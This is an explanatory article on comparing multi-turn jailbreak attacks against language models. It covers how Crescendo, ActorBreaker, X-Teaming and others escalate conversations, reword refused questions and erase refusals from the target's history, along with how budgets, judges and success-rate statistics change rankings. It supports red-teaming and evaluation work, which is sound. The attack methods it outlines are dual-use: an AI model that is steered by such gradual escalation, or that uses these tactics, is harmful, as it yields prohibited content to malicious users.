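# Reference attacker configurations for comparing multi-turn jailbreak robustness

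## How an automated multi-turn attack works and what has to be set

A jailbreak is a message, or a series of messages, that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Developers and outside researchers try to jailbreak models to test their safeguards before malicious users do. The simplest jailbreaks fit in one message, while a multi-turn jailbreak takes place over a conversation. It typically opens with harmless questions on a related subject and moves towards the harmful request in small steps, often by asking the model to expand on something in its last reply. Doing this by hand is slow, so studies that need hundreds of conversations use a second language model as the attacker.

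The target is the model under test, together with its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and any filters around it. The attacker model writes the messages to the target. A judge, usually another language model or a trained classifier, reads the target's replies and decides whether they fulfil the harmful request, called the goal. Goals usually come from a public list such as HarmBench or AdvBench. The main result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals on which the judge found a success within the limits the researchers set.

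That figure depends on how the researchers set up the attacker as well as on the target, and they have many settings to choose.

### One pass through the loop

Crescendo is a good attack to start with because its loop is simple. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a program that automates it, with GPT-4 as the attacker model. At the start of each round, the attacker has the goal, some worked examples of the technique, and a log of its earlier questions with a summary of each reply. It uses these to write the next question. The harness, which is the code that connects the models and keeps the records, adds the question to the conversation and sends it to the target.

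When the reply comes back, a refusal judge checks whether the target declined or a content filter was triggered. If so, the harness deletes the question from the target's conversation but keeps it in the attacker's log, marked as refused, and the attacker tries another wording. It can do this at most ten times. If the target did answer, the main judge returns a success flag, a percentage score and a written reason. A second judge then reviews that reason, because GPT-4 sometimes wrote that a reply completed the task but did not mark it as a success, on the ground that doing so would breach its safety rules. The verdict goes back to the attacker and the next round begins.

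The deletion is easy to overlook, but it means the target receives the reworded question in a conversation that contains no refusal, while the attacker still has a full record of what failed.

Other attacks run some version of the same cycle, and after each reply a controller has four options:

- advance to the next turn, a turn being one message and reply that stay in the conversation;
- retry the same turn, after removing the failed exchange;
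- restart, which means abandoning the conversation and opening a new one for the same goal;
- stop, because the judge has found a success or the budget has run out.

*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static attackers, which write all their messages before the conversation starts, from interactive attackers, which write each message based on the replies so far. An interactive attacker usually needs a judge inside the loop to determine when to stop, but Feng and colleagues train theirs to decide this itself.

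### Five parts

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, rebuilt five published attacks inside one harness, and for that they had to cut all five into the same pieces. They write an attack as

$$\mathcal{A} = (\mathcal{E}, \pi, \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{C}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the evaluation function (the judge), $\pi$ the strategy, $\mathcal{G}$ prompt generation, $\mathcal{U}$ prompt refinement and $\mathcal{C}$ flow control. Write $x$ for the goal, $\mathcal{M}$ for the target and $H_{t-1}$ for the conversation before turn $t$. A turn begins when the generator writes a message from the strategy, the goal, the conversation and the earlier scores:

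$$q_t \sim \mathcal{G}_\gamma(\pi, x, H_{t-1}, e_{<t}).$$

The target receives the message and the conversation so far and returns a reply, $r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$. The judge compares that reply with the goal and returns a score, $e_t = \mathcal{E}(r_t, x)$. The controller then uses the score and the updated conversation to pick the next action, $a_t = \mathcal{C}(H_t, e_t)$. If that action is a retry, refinement replaces the message, $q_t \leftarrow \mathcal{U}(q_t, e_t)$, and the attack stays at the same step of the plan. The setting $\gamma$ is "offline" when the attacker writes its messages in advance and "online" when it writes them one by one. Strategy and generation are separate parts because the messages can be badly written even when the plan (a persona, an order of topics) is good.

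The five attacks fit the scheme as follows.

- Crescendo has a fixed strategy and online generation, and its flow control responds to refusals by withdrawing the question and rephrasing it.
- Chain of Attack, from Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, drafts a chain of messages offline and then measures how close in meaning each reply comes to the goal, in order to decide whether to go on, rewrite the current message or step back a turn.
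- Foot-in-the-Door, from Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Foot-In-The-Door*, prepares a ladder of increasingly harmful queries, removes any that the target refuses, and then either adds a milder step in between or presses the target to bring its last answer into line.
- ActorBreaker, from Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, plans each conversation offline around an "actor" linked to the goal (a person, a book, a social movement), rewords refused queries, and switches to another actor when a conversation fails.
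- X-Teaming, from Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, generates a pool of plans, writes its messages online, rewrites a message when the judge's score falls, and takes up another plan when one fails.

The original attacks don't fit this scheme neatly. Russinovich and colleagues' Crescendo has a separate refusal judge and a second judge that checks the first. Zhang and colleagues' version instead uses a five-point judge and treats the lowest score as a refusal. The name "Crescendo" can therefore refer to different programs in different papers.

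The single letter for the evaluation function also covers two roles. An in-loop judge steers or stops the attack, and a final judge gives the verdict that enters the ASR. Feng and colleagues separate these roles and, for their main metric, have the final judge read only the last reply. In X-Teaming, a top score from the GPT-4o judge on any reply ends the attack and counts as a success.

The five letters don't fix everything. Whoever runs the attack still has to choose the attacker model, its sampling settings, how much history it keeps, and how many turns, retries and restarts it gets. Together these choices make up the attacker configuration, and the original papers have little of it in common. Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 as the attacker and ran every model at temperature 0.5 (temperature sets how random a model's output is). Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o at temperature 1 against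 targets at 0. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o at 0.5 to write the plans and a smaller open model, Qwen-2.5-32B, at 0.3 to write the messages. Weng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini.

### Two things called "multi-turn"

In all five attacks, the target receives a growing conversation. PAIR, an older attack introduced by Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, is sometimes also called multi-turn, but its target receives each prompt as the opening message of a fresh conversation. Only the attacker model keeps the full history. It writes a prompt, then uses the target's reply and the judge's score to write a better one. By default, PAIR runs 30 streams of up to three steps each, for at most 90 queries per goal.

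*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) gives the multi-turn attacks one attempt of at most five turns and gives PAIR five iterations, so that both query the target about equally often. This is a sensible way to match the number of queries, but the attacks still test different things. Five turns of Crescendo test whether the safeguards hold as context accumulates, while five iterations of PAIR test whether they hold against the best single message the attacker can find in five tries. A defence that detects escalation within a conversation could help against Crescendo but would not help against PAIR, which sends each message in a new conversation.

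The two designs overlap. A retry in Crescendo works like PAIR within a conversation, since the attacker learns from an exchange that is no longer in the target's history. Whether a restart also works like PAIR depends on what the attacker remembers. Russinovich and colleagues clear both the attacker's and the target's histories before each new run, so their runs are independent. An attacker that kept its notes from one conversation to the next would be using PAIR's approach across whole conversations.

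### Counting what the attacker used

In a hypothetical attack, the attacker has one goal and a five-turn plan. In the first conversation, the target answers turns 1, 2 and 5 immediately, and answers turns 3 and 4 only after each is refused and reworded once. The judge rules that no reply fulfils the goal, so the controller starts a second conversation. This time the target answers all five messages, and the judge rules that the fifth reply fulfils the goal.

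| | Turns | Retries | Target queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Second conversation | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Whole attack | 10 | 2 | 12 |

A paper could accurately report that this attack succeeded in five turns, but the attack took twelve target queries. A target query is any call to the target, including calls the harness later discards. Chain of Attack would need about twice as many for the same sequence of events, because at each step it also sends the target a query without any history, to see how much the conversation is contributing. Those extra exchanges never appear in the transcript. Chain of Attack can also step back or stay on a turn, which is why *TRACE* (2026), in setting a budget for each attack, notes that for Chain of Attack "turn counts do not measure effort".

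Even a simple limit on turns needs a rule for whether refusals count. In the algorithm that Russinovich and colleagues published, a refusal uses up a round, so a limit of five would have ended the first conversation above at the refusal of turn 4, with only three turns completed. In PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for automated attacks, withdrawing a refused question leaves the turn count unchanged, according to Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.multi_turn.crescendo*, so the attacker would have got all five turns. The default limits in that code are ten turns and ten withdrawals, which allow up to twenty target queries. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), which uses PyRIT, gives both limits, so readers can work out the maximum number of queries, which they couldn't do from the turn limit alone.

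The published settings differ a good deal in queries per goal. ActorBreaker runs three conversations of at most five queries each, for a maximum of 15 per goal, not counting any rewording. Foot-in-the-Door has twelve levels and three attempts, and Weng and colleagues report an average of 16 queries per goal. X-Teaming allows ten plans, seven turns per plan and up to four rewrites per turn. If every rewrite goes to the target, each turn can take five queries, for a maximum of 7 × 5 × 10 = 350, although successful conversations took only about four turns. Zhang and colleagues account for the difference between turns and queries by capping turns and exchanges with the target separately. Their more generous setting allows five turns and up to 50 exchanges.

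In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these ambiguities by counting each reply the target generates as one call, even when a single batched request returns several. They count calls to the attacker model separately. They designed the protocol for attacks that send isolated prompts, but this way of counting also works for conversations.

The number of restarts directly affects the ASR. Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo ten times on each of 50 goals against GPT-4. The average success rate over those runs was 56.2%, but the attack succeeded at least once on 98% of the goals.

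### Three comparisons

To find out which of several attacks works best against one target, an attack designer has to keep the target, goals, final judge and budget the same throughout. Even then, the result may hold only for that budget. One study compared TAP, in which an attacker model searches a branching tree of prompts, with Best-of-N, which sends many random variations of a prompt. Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five target calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after a hundred.

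A developer or customer who wants to compare several models under one attack has to keep the attacker configuration the same for each. Published comparisons don't always do this, even within one table. Rahman and colleagues report attack success rates for X-Teaming of 94.3% against GPT-4o and 67.9% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the attack on Claude had a larger budget, with 50 plans instead of 10, 10 turns instead of 7, and 5 rewrites per turn instead of 4. At equal budgets the gap between the two models would presumably be wider.

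Most readers, though, compare figures from different papers because those are the figures available. For Crescendo against GPT-4o on HarmBench, Ren and colleagues report 62.0% and Rahman and colleagues 46.0%. The same two tables agree to the decimal on Crescendo against both Llama-3 models, which suggests that some of the numbers have a common origin and others do not. For Chain of Attack against GPT-4o, the two papers report 18.8% and 17.5%, while Zhang and colleagues got 92.5% using that attack's own style of judge and a generous budget. Such differences can be attributed to the attack or the target only if the figures estimate comparable quantities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a medical example in which a new treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate, which does not show that the new treatment is better.

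## When two attack success rates measure the same quantity

Suppose a new attack succeeds on 65% of goals and an older one on 40%. The difference is a fact about those two runs, but researchers usually also want to claim that the new attack would do better on other goals of the same kind, and that this makes it the better attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft set out what must be true before anyone can make those claims.

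### What an attack success rate estimates

They start from a distinction in statistics. An estimate is the figure that a study reports, and an estimand is the quantity that the researchers want to know. A poll of a thousand voters gives an estimate, while the estimand is the share of all voters. For an ASR, the estimand is a probability $\alpha$ that the attack succeeds, and it has no definite value until the researchers have specified a threat model, which has three parts:

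- the success criterion $s$, meaning which replies really count as harmful for a given goal;
- the distribution of goals $D$, the wider population that the test goals stand for;
- the conditions $c$, which include the attacker's resources, its information and its constraints.

In practice, a judge stands in for $s$, a list of perhaps a hundred requests stands in for $D$, and the code and its settings implement $c$. Researchers also need a rule for turning several attempts at one goal into a single verdict, and the choice of rule affects $\alpha$ too.

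Two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands are comparable, so that a difference between them would support the claim in question. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. In the medical example, comparing two-year survival with three-year survival fails the first condition. Enrolling more patients would not help, because it would only make the estimates more precise, and the two quantities would still not be comparable.

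Papers use "attack success rate" (ASR) for several different quantities. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines it as the share of responses that break the rules, whereas most jailbreak papers report the share of goals the attack achieves. If an attack gets five responses for each of ten goals, and one response per goal is harmful, its ASR is 20% by the first definition and 100% by the second. "Top-1 ASR" is also ambiguous. Some papers count a goal as met if any of the attack's prompts works on it. GPTFuzzer, a template-based attack, instead uses the success rate of the single template that does best over all goals. If two templates each work on a different half of the goals, the top-1 ASR is 100% by the first definition and 50% by GPTFuzzer's.

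### One response against 392

The paper's main case is a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. Their attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, such as temperature, that control how the target generates text. They compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of characters to the request and improves that string over 500 steps. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31.

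For GCG, Huang and colleagues generated one response per goal, using the final string and one decoding setting. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge to classify. So GCG's 0.31 estimates how often a single response is harmful, while Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is roughly an estimate of how often at least one of 392 is.

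A short derivation shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the probability that one response to a given goal is harmful. It is harmless with probability $1-p$. If the responses are independent, all $K$ of them are harmless with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$ this is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$. The table gives a few other values.

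| Success rate per response | 1 response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 392 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | about 100% |

A target that produces a harmful response once in a hundred tries will nearly always pass a one-response test and fail a 392-response test. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these two figures. For a closer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps works.

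They also tested whether the decoding settings caused the high score. For each of 100 requests, they drew 49 responses under every one of the 49 settings. On the 13B model, the single-response ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 ASR rose steadily with temperature because higher temperatures spread the successes over more requests. A target that complies 40% of the time on one request and never on another has an average ASR of 20%, the same as a target that complies 20% of the time on both. After 49 tries, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on one request against the first target and on both against the second.

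### Plain repetition as a baseline

If repeated attempts alone can raise an ASR, a sophisticated attack should have to beat plain requests that get the same number of attempts. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models and counted a goal as met if any of about 50 attempts worked. Their baseline, the unmodified requests, got only one response per request and had an ASR of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the same 160 requests at temperature 2.0 and got an ASR of 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

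The comparison is suggestive but not exact, because the two studies used different judges. A later experiment gives some reason to doubt Chouldechova and colleagues' expectation that the judges would mostly agree. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at the more ordinary temperature of 0.8. A keyword check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave an ASR of 100%. The classifier from Huang and colleagues' study, which Chouldechova and colleagues had also used, gave 80%. A Qwen3 model that followed detailed scoring instructions gave 50%, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

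If the classifier is as lenient at temperature 2.0, where replies are likely to be even less coherent, 0.83 is probably too high. But repeating requests still raised the success rate substantially. With one response per request, the same model had scored zero under all three automated judges, and even the lowest of the later estimates is well above that.

### Goals that differ in difficulty

The formula holds for one goal at a time. Using an average ASR as $p$ gives the correct average after $K$ attempts only if all goals are equally hard. Crescendo's ten runs against GPT-4, for example, averaged 56.2%. If every goal had had that chance of success in each run, fewer than one in 3,000 would have resisted all ten, but one of the 50 goals did.

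Hard goals matter more as attempts accumulate, because attacks on the easy ones have already succeeded. For a single goal, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many goals, that chance can shrink much more slowly, roughly as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports this pattern for repeated attempts at both mathematics problems and jailbreaks, except for one Llama 3 model whose goals lacked the long tail of very hard cases.

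Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a method of prediction. They assume that the success probabilities of the goals follow a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $N$ this gives

$$\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a},$$

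where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. A small $a$ means that many goals have a success probability close to zero, so the ASR climbs slowly. From 100 attempts per goal, the method predicted the ASR after 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two percentage points, against about 12 for a simple baseline. In the same study, an attack that makes random changes to the text did worse than a rival called ADV-LLM on a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, and had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

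A reader who has only the average success rate from one paper can't calculate what it would be with the number of attempts used in another. That calculation requires the results for each goal, which few papers publish.

### Errors in the judge and the goals

Even when two estimands match, the judge can drive the measurements apart. Let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. A fraction $\alpha$ of the attacks really succeed, and the judge flags TPR of those. It also flags FPR of the remaining $1-\alpha$. With one attempt per goal, the expected result is therefore

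$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that are equally vulnerable, at $\alpha = 0.5$, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. One target scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. These figures imply the following error rates.

| | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
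| Target A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Target B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 0.60 |

The judge is more likely to count B's replies as successful attacks, perhaps because of how B writes. Its overall accuracy does not show this, because the extra false positives on B exactly offset the extra successes it correctly identifies.

Someone who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true value:

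$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction of this kind, with the error rates estimated from a sample of replies that humans have also labelled. In the example, the correction gives 0.5 for both targets. The labelled replies have to come from the target being scored, because correcting B's score with A's error rates would give 0.73, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 0.60. The formula also covers only one verdict per goal, so it doesn't account for the repeated chances of a wrong verdict when an attack searches until the judge marks a reply as a success.

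There is good evidence that judges' errors vary in this way. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one attack with two judges, its success rate was 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% on Claude Haiku according to a rule-based judge, but 36% and 64% according to a judge based on ChatGPT. Unless the judges applied different criteria, at least one must have erred differently on the two models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on more than 6,000 replies. The HarmBench judge's accuracy on replies to plain harmful requests was 45% for one target and 58% for another. Both are close to guessing, but the sample was unusually hard because the researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the easily classified refusals.

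The judges do better on more ordinary samples. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six of them on two sets of human-labelled replies. On the set that included refusals, the best judge agreed with the humans 92.3% of the time and had a false positive rate of 5.8%. On the set without refusals, the JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. Automated judges seem usable, but accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much they will distort a comparison.

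The list of goals can also be flawed. Chu and colleagues' 160 "harmful" requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps, which no provider's rules would forbid on any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests under "political activities" against OpenAI's policy at the time. They found that fulfilling one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many of the ten are only questions about whether the model *can* do something. Llama 3 responded to some of these by offering to help and asking for details. A single-turn test can't show what the model would do once it had those details, but a multi-turn attacker could supply them, so the same request may be a sound goal in a multi-turn study but not in a single-turn one.

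### What counts as a condition in a conversation

Chouldechova and colleagues worked with single prompts, but their argument applies with more force to conversations, because every setting in the attacker configuration is one of the conditions. For example, Crescendo deletes refused questions from the target's conversation. A study with this feature estimates how often attacks succeed when the attacker can erase refusals, while a study without it estimates how often they succeed when refusals stay in the conversation. Both are worth knowing, since some chat interfaces let users edit earlier messages and some don't, but they are different quantities. Changing the attacker model, its memory or its stopping rule also changes the quantity being measured. So does tuning the attack's prompts on the test goals rather than on separate ones, because prompts tuned on the test goals will usually do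 better on them.

In a multi-turn attack, $K$ should be the number of complete runs that share no memory, and $p$ the chance that one such run succeeds. Individual turns don't count as attempts, because each message depends on the replies before it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes and adapts each to the last has run one trial. The hypothetical attack with two conversations and twelve target queries would have $K = 2$. If the attacker had carried notes from the first conversation into the second, the formula would not apply, because the second run would have had a different chance of success.

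### What a reference attacker would repair

A reference attacker would give every study the same attacker configuration. If two laboratories ran it against different targets, with the same goals and final judge, the quantities they estimated would differ only in the target. That would rule out mismatches such as comparing 392 responses with one. Designers of new attacks could also compare their attacks with it, although they would still need plain repetition as a baseline. An attack that can send the target 350 queries per goal, as X-Teaming can, should beat sending the bare request 350 times.

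The gap between 0.60 and 0.46 would remain, because it arises even when the attacks are identical. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that standardisation is not enough, and one of their examples suggests that it can even hide a fault. Mazeika and colleagues, who built HarmBench, found that measured ASRs fell when targets wrote longer replies, and they recommended fixing the length. But extra text at the end of a harmful reply is unlikely to make it harmless, so the judge probably makes more mistakes on long replies. If so, fixing the length makes the scores more uniform without improving the judge. Standardising weak goals would likewise leave them weak, and every laboratory would report the same misleading figure.

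Choosing a threat model is separate from making success rates comparable. A reference attacker with five turns and no restarts would yield comparable rates for attackers who give up after one short conversation. A company worried about people who keep trying for days would learn little from those rates.

An attacker can also be too strong or too weak to distinguish between targets. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptably safe ones. A failure is therefore nine times as likely against a safe model as against an unsafe one (0.9 versus 0.1). If the attack instead succeeded 85% of the time against safe models and still 90% of the time against unsafe ones, a failure would be only one and a half times as likely against a safe model (0.15 versus 0.1).

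## How budgets, judges and attack methods change the ranking

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to find out how much of an attack's reported success comes from the attack itself and how much from the settings around it. They ran Crescendo, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming on the same 159 goals, the standard subset of HarmBench. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the messages for all five attacks, and GPT-4o did all the judging. From this common setup, they varied the budget and the judge, and then exchanged parts between the attacks.

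The evaluation used two budgets, both with a limit of five turns per conversation. The abundant budget allows up to 50 exchanges with the target per goal and is meant to follow each attack's original design. The limited budget allows ten exchanges and no restarts.

| Attack | Abundant budget | Limited budget |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 10 retries per turn | 3 retries per turn |
| Chain of Attack | best of 3 drafted chains, up to 5 rewrites per retry | 1 chain, up to 3 rewrites per retry |
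| Foot-in-the-Door | 3 drafted ladders of queries | 1 ladder |
| ActorBreaker | 5 actors | 1 actor |
| X-Teaming | 10 plans, 3 retries per turn | 1 plan, 3 retries per turn |

Even the abundant budget is tight for X-Teaming, because ten plans of five turns each use up all 50 exchanges before a single retry.

### Cutting the budget

The table gives each attack's success rate in percent, first with the abundant budget and then with the limited one.

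| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 → 79.3 | 24.1 → 24.8 | 72.3 → 73.0 | 61.0 → 57.9 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 → 80.5 | 81.1 → 45.9 | 97.5 → 84.3 | 83.7 → 62.9 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 → 79.3 | 71.1 → 65.4 | 92.5 → 92.5 | 93.1 → 88.7 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 → 30.8 | 35.2 → 15.1 | 59.8 → 23.9 | 52.2 → 25.2 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 → 71.7 | 56.6 → 31.8 | 89.9 → 69.2 | 76.6 → 45.3 |

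With the limited budget instead of the abundant one, ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half on every target, while Crescendo's barely changed. These uneven drops changed the order of the attacks. Against Llama-3-8B, X-Teaming led Crescendo by about 16 points with the abundant budget and trailed it by about 13 with the limited one.

The limited budget reduces exchanges and removes restarts, but a third set of runs in the same study, with 20 exchanges and no restarts, helps separate the two effects. X-Teaming's five turns with three retries each need at most 5 × 4 = 20 exchanges, so the 20-exchange cap could never cut it short. Against GPT-5, X-Teaming scored 56.6% with ten plans, 32.7% with one plan and 20 exchanges, and 31.8% with one plan and ten exchanges. Against Llama-3-8B, the figures were 76.6%, 47.8% and 45.3%. Nearly all of the loss on these two targets came from the missing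 restarts. The ten-exchange cap mattered more on GPT-4o, where the figures were 87.9%, 81.8% and 71.7%.

Crescendo gets one conversation per goal under both budgets, and only the number of retries changes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Crescendo searches efficiently, which may be true, but an abundant budget that included restarts, such as the ten independent runs in Russinovich and colleagues' own test, would probably have made it look sensitive to its budget too.

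Budgets also change the ranking of single-turn attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested science-fiction stories, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. On Vicuna-7B, rewriting scored 64% and DeepInception 32% when rewriting had five separate searches and DeepInception had one response. When they cut rewriting to one search and gave DeepInception five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%.

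### Requiring three judges to agree

The rates above come from each attack's own style of judge. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door use yes-or-no judges, and the other three attacks use a five-point scale whose top score is for replies that fulfil the request completely. All three judges are GPT-4o, with different instructions about what counts as a success. The Chain of Attack judge, for instance, receives an example in which the target apologises, declines, and then offers something related to the task, and must count that reply as a success. On the five-point scale, a reply that gives only general information with a warning scores 2.

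Zhang and colleagues then counted an attack as successful only if all three judges agreed. The success rates against GPT-4o, in percent, changed as follows.

| Attack | Own judge, abundant budget | All three judges, abundant budget | All three judges, limited budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
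| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 72.6 | 59.8 |

Foot-in-the-Door's score fell by 69 points even though the attack did not change. The leniency of the Foot-in-the-Door judge explains only part of the drop. The Chain of Attack judge is about as lenient on most of the attacks, but it counted fewer than half as many successes in Foot-in-the-Door's conversations. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge written for one attack can overfit to that attack's style of reply.

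The stopping rule probably matters too. Each attack's own judge decides when it stops, so a lenient judge can end the attack before a later turn produces a reply that all three judges would accept. In that case, the agreement rule would understate what Foot-in-the-Door can do. This could also explain why the larger budget didn't raise its success rate under the agreement rule but more than doubled ActorBreaker's. Rerunning Foot-in-the-Door with the stricter judge deciding when to stop would test this.

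Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than it appears. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four separately trained judges agreed almost unanimously on several goals but were usually wrong. When all but one of the judges misclassified a reply, the last one usually did too. Three judges that are the same model with different instructions are likely to share even more errors. The agreement rule should remove some false successes, but it can't catch a mistake that GPT-4o makes under all three sets of instructions, and it discards every real success that any one judge misses.

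Other studies find that the judge can change the ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong came first under a keyword check, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under a Qwen3 judge with detailed instructions, at 2.7%. They read 50 of the final replies from one target, and 31 had simply translated the request back into English. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N drops from the highest success rate to the lowest once the researchers multiply each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real.

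### What 159 goals can resolve

Some of the remaining gaps are small, so it matters how much of a difference could be chance. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ independently drawn goals, the standard error of its success rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $n = 159$ and $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±8 points. When two independent rates are compared, each with the same $n$, their variances add. The 95% interval for the difference is then about ±11 points if both rates are near 50%, and about ±9.5 points if both are near 25%.

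These intervals are somewhat too wide for MT-JailBench, because every attack faced the same goals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a paired analysis in such cases. It subtracts the results goal by goal, so that differences in difficulty between the goals partly cancel:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)-2c}{n}},$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the two results on a goal. If the correlation were 0.5 and both rates were near 50%, the interval would shrink from ±11 to about ±8. Readers need the result for each goal to calculate $c$, and they can't get it from a table of averages.

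Statisticians disagree about whether 159 goals are enough for these formulas, which assume that the average follows a bell curve. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) accepts this assumption for more than about 100 questions, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred and recommends Bayesian intervals instead. When rates are well away from 0% and 100%, the formulas should be good enough to show which gaps are too small to interpret.

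The Crescendo results give a rough idea of the noise between runs. Against GPT-4o, Crescendo scored 79.3% with 10 exchanges, 78.6% with 20 and 74.2% with 50. Against Llama-3-70B, it scored 73.0%, 68.6% and 72.3% with the same budgets. A larger budget is unlikely to hurt an attack, so differences of four or five points between runs are probably mostly noise.

### The ranking with both controlled

With the limited budget and all three judges, Crescendo came first on GPT-4o and both Llama models, and X-Teaming came first on GPT-5, by 25.2% to 18.3%. The gaps between the two attacks range from four to eight points, and the unpaired intervals are wider than that on every target, so the study doesn't establish which is better. Both are well ahead of ActorBreaker and Foot-in-the-Door on every target except GPT-5, where all five rates are low and Crescendo's lead over ActorBreaker is within the margin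 of error. Chain of Attack had the highest rate on GPT-4o under its own judge, but in this setup it fell to third, at 44.7%.

This ranking depends on how Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. The original X-Teaming of Rahman and colleagues reached 94.3% against GPT-4o. The MT-JailBench version, which has fewer turns and retries and uses Qwen-2.5-32B instead of GPT-4o to write the plans, reached 87.9%. *ATTCK-R* (2026) uses a third version, with ten plans, eight turns and three retries. ActorBreaker's score fell further in MT-JailBench. Rahman and colleagues put it 9.8 points behind X-Teaming on GPT-4o, at 84.5%, while Zhang and colleagues got 64.8% with the abundant budget, even though they allowed five actors instead of the original three. The attacker model may be the reason, since Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o in the original, but MT-JailBench has only one attacker model and so can't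 test this.

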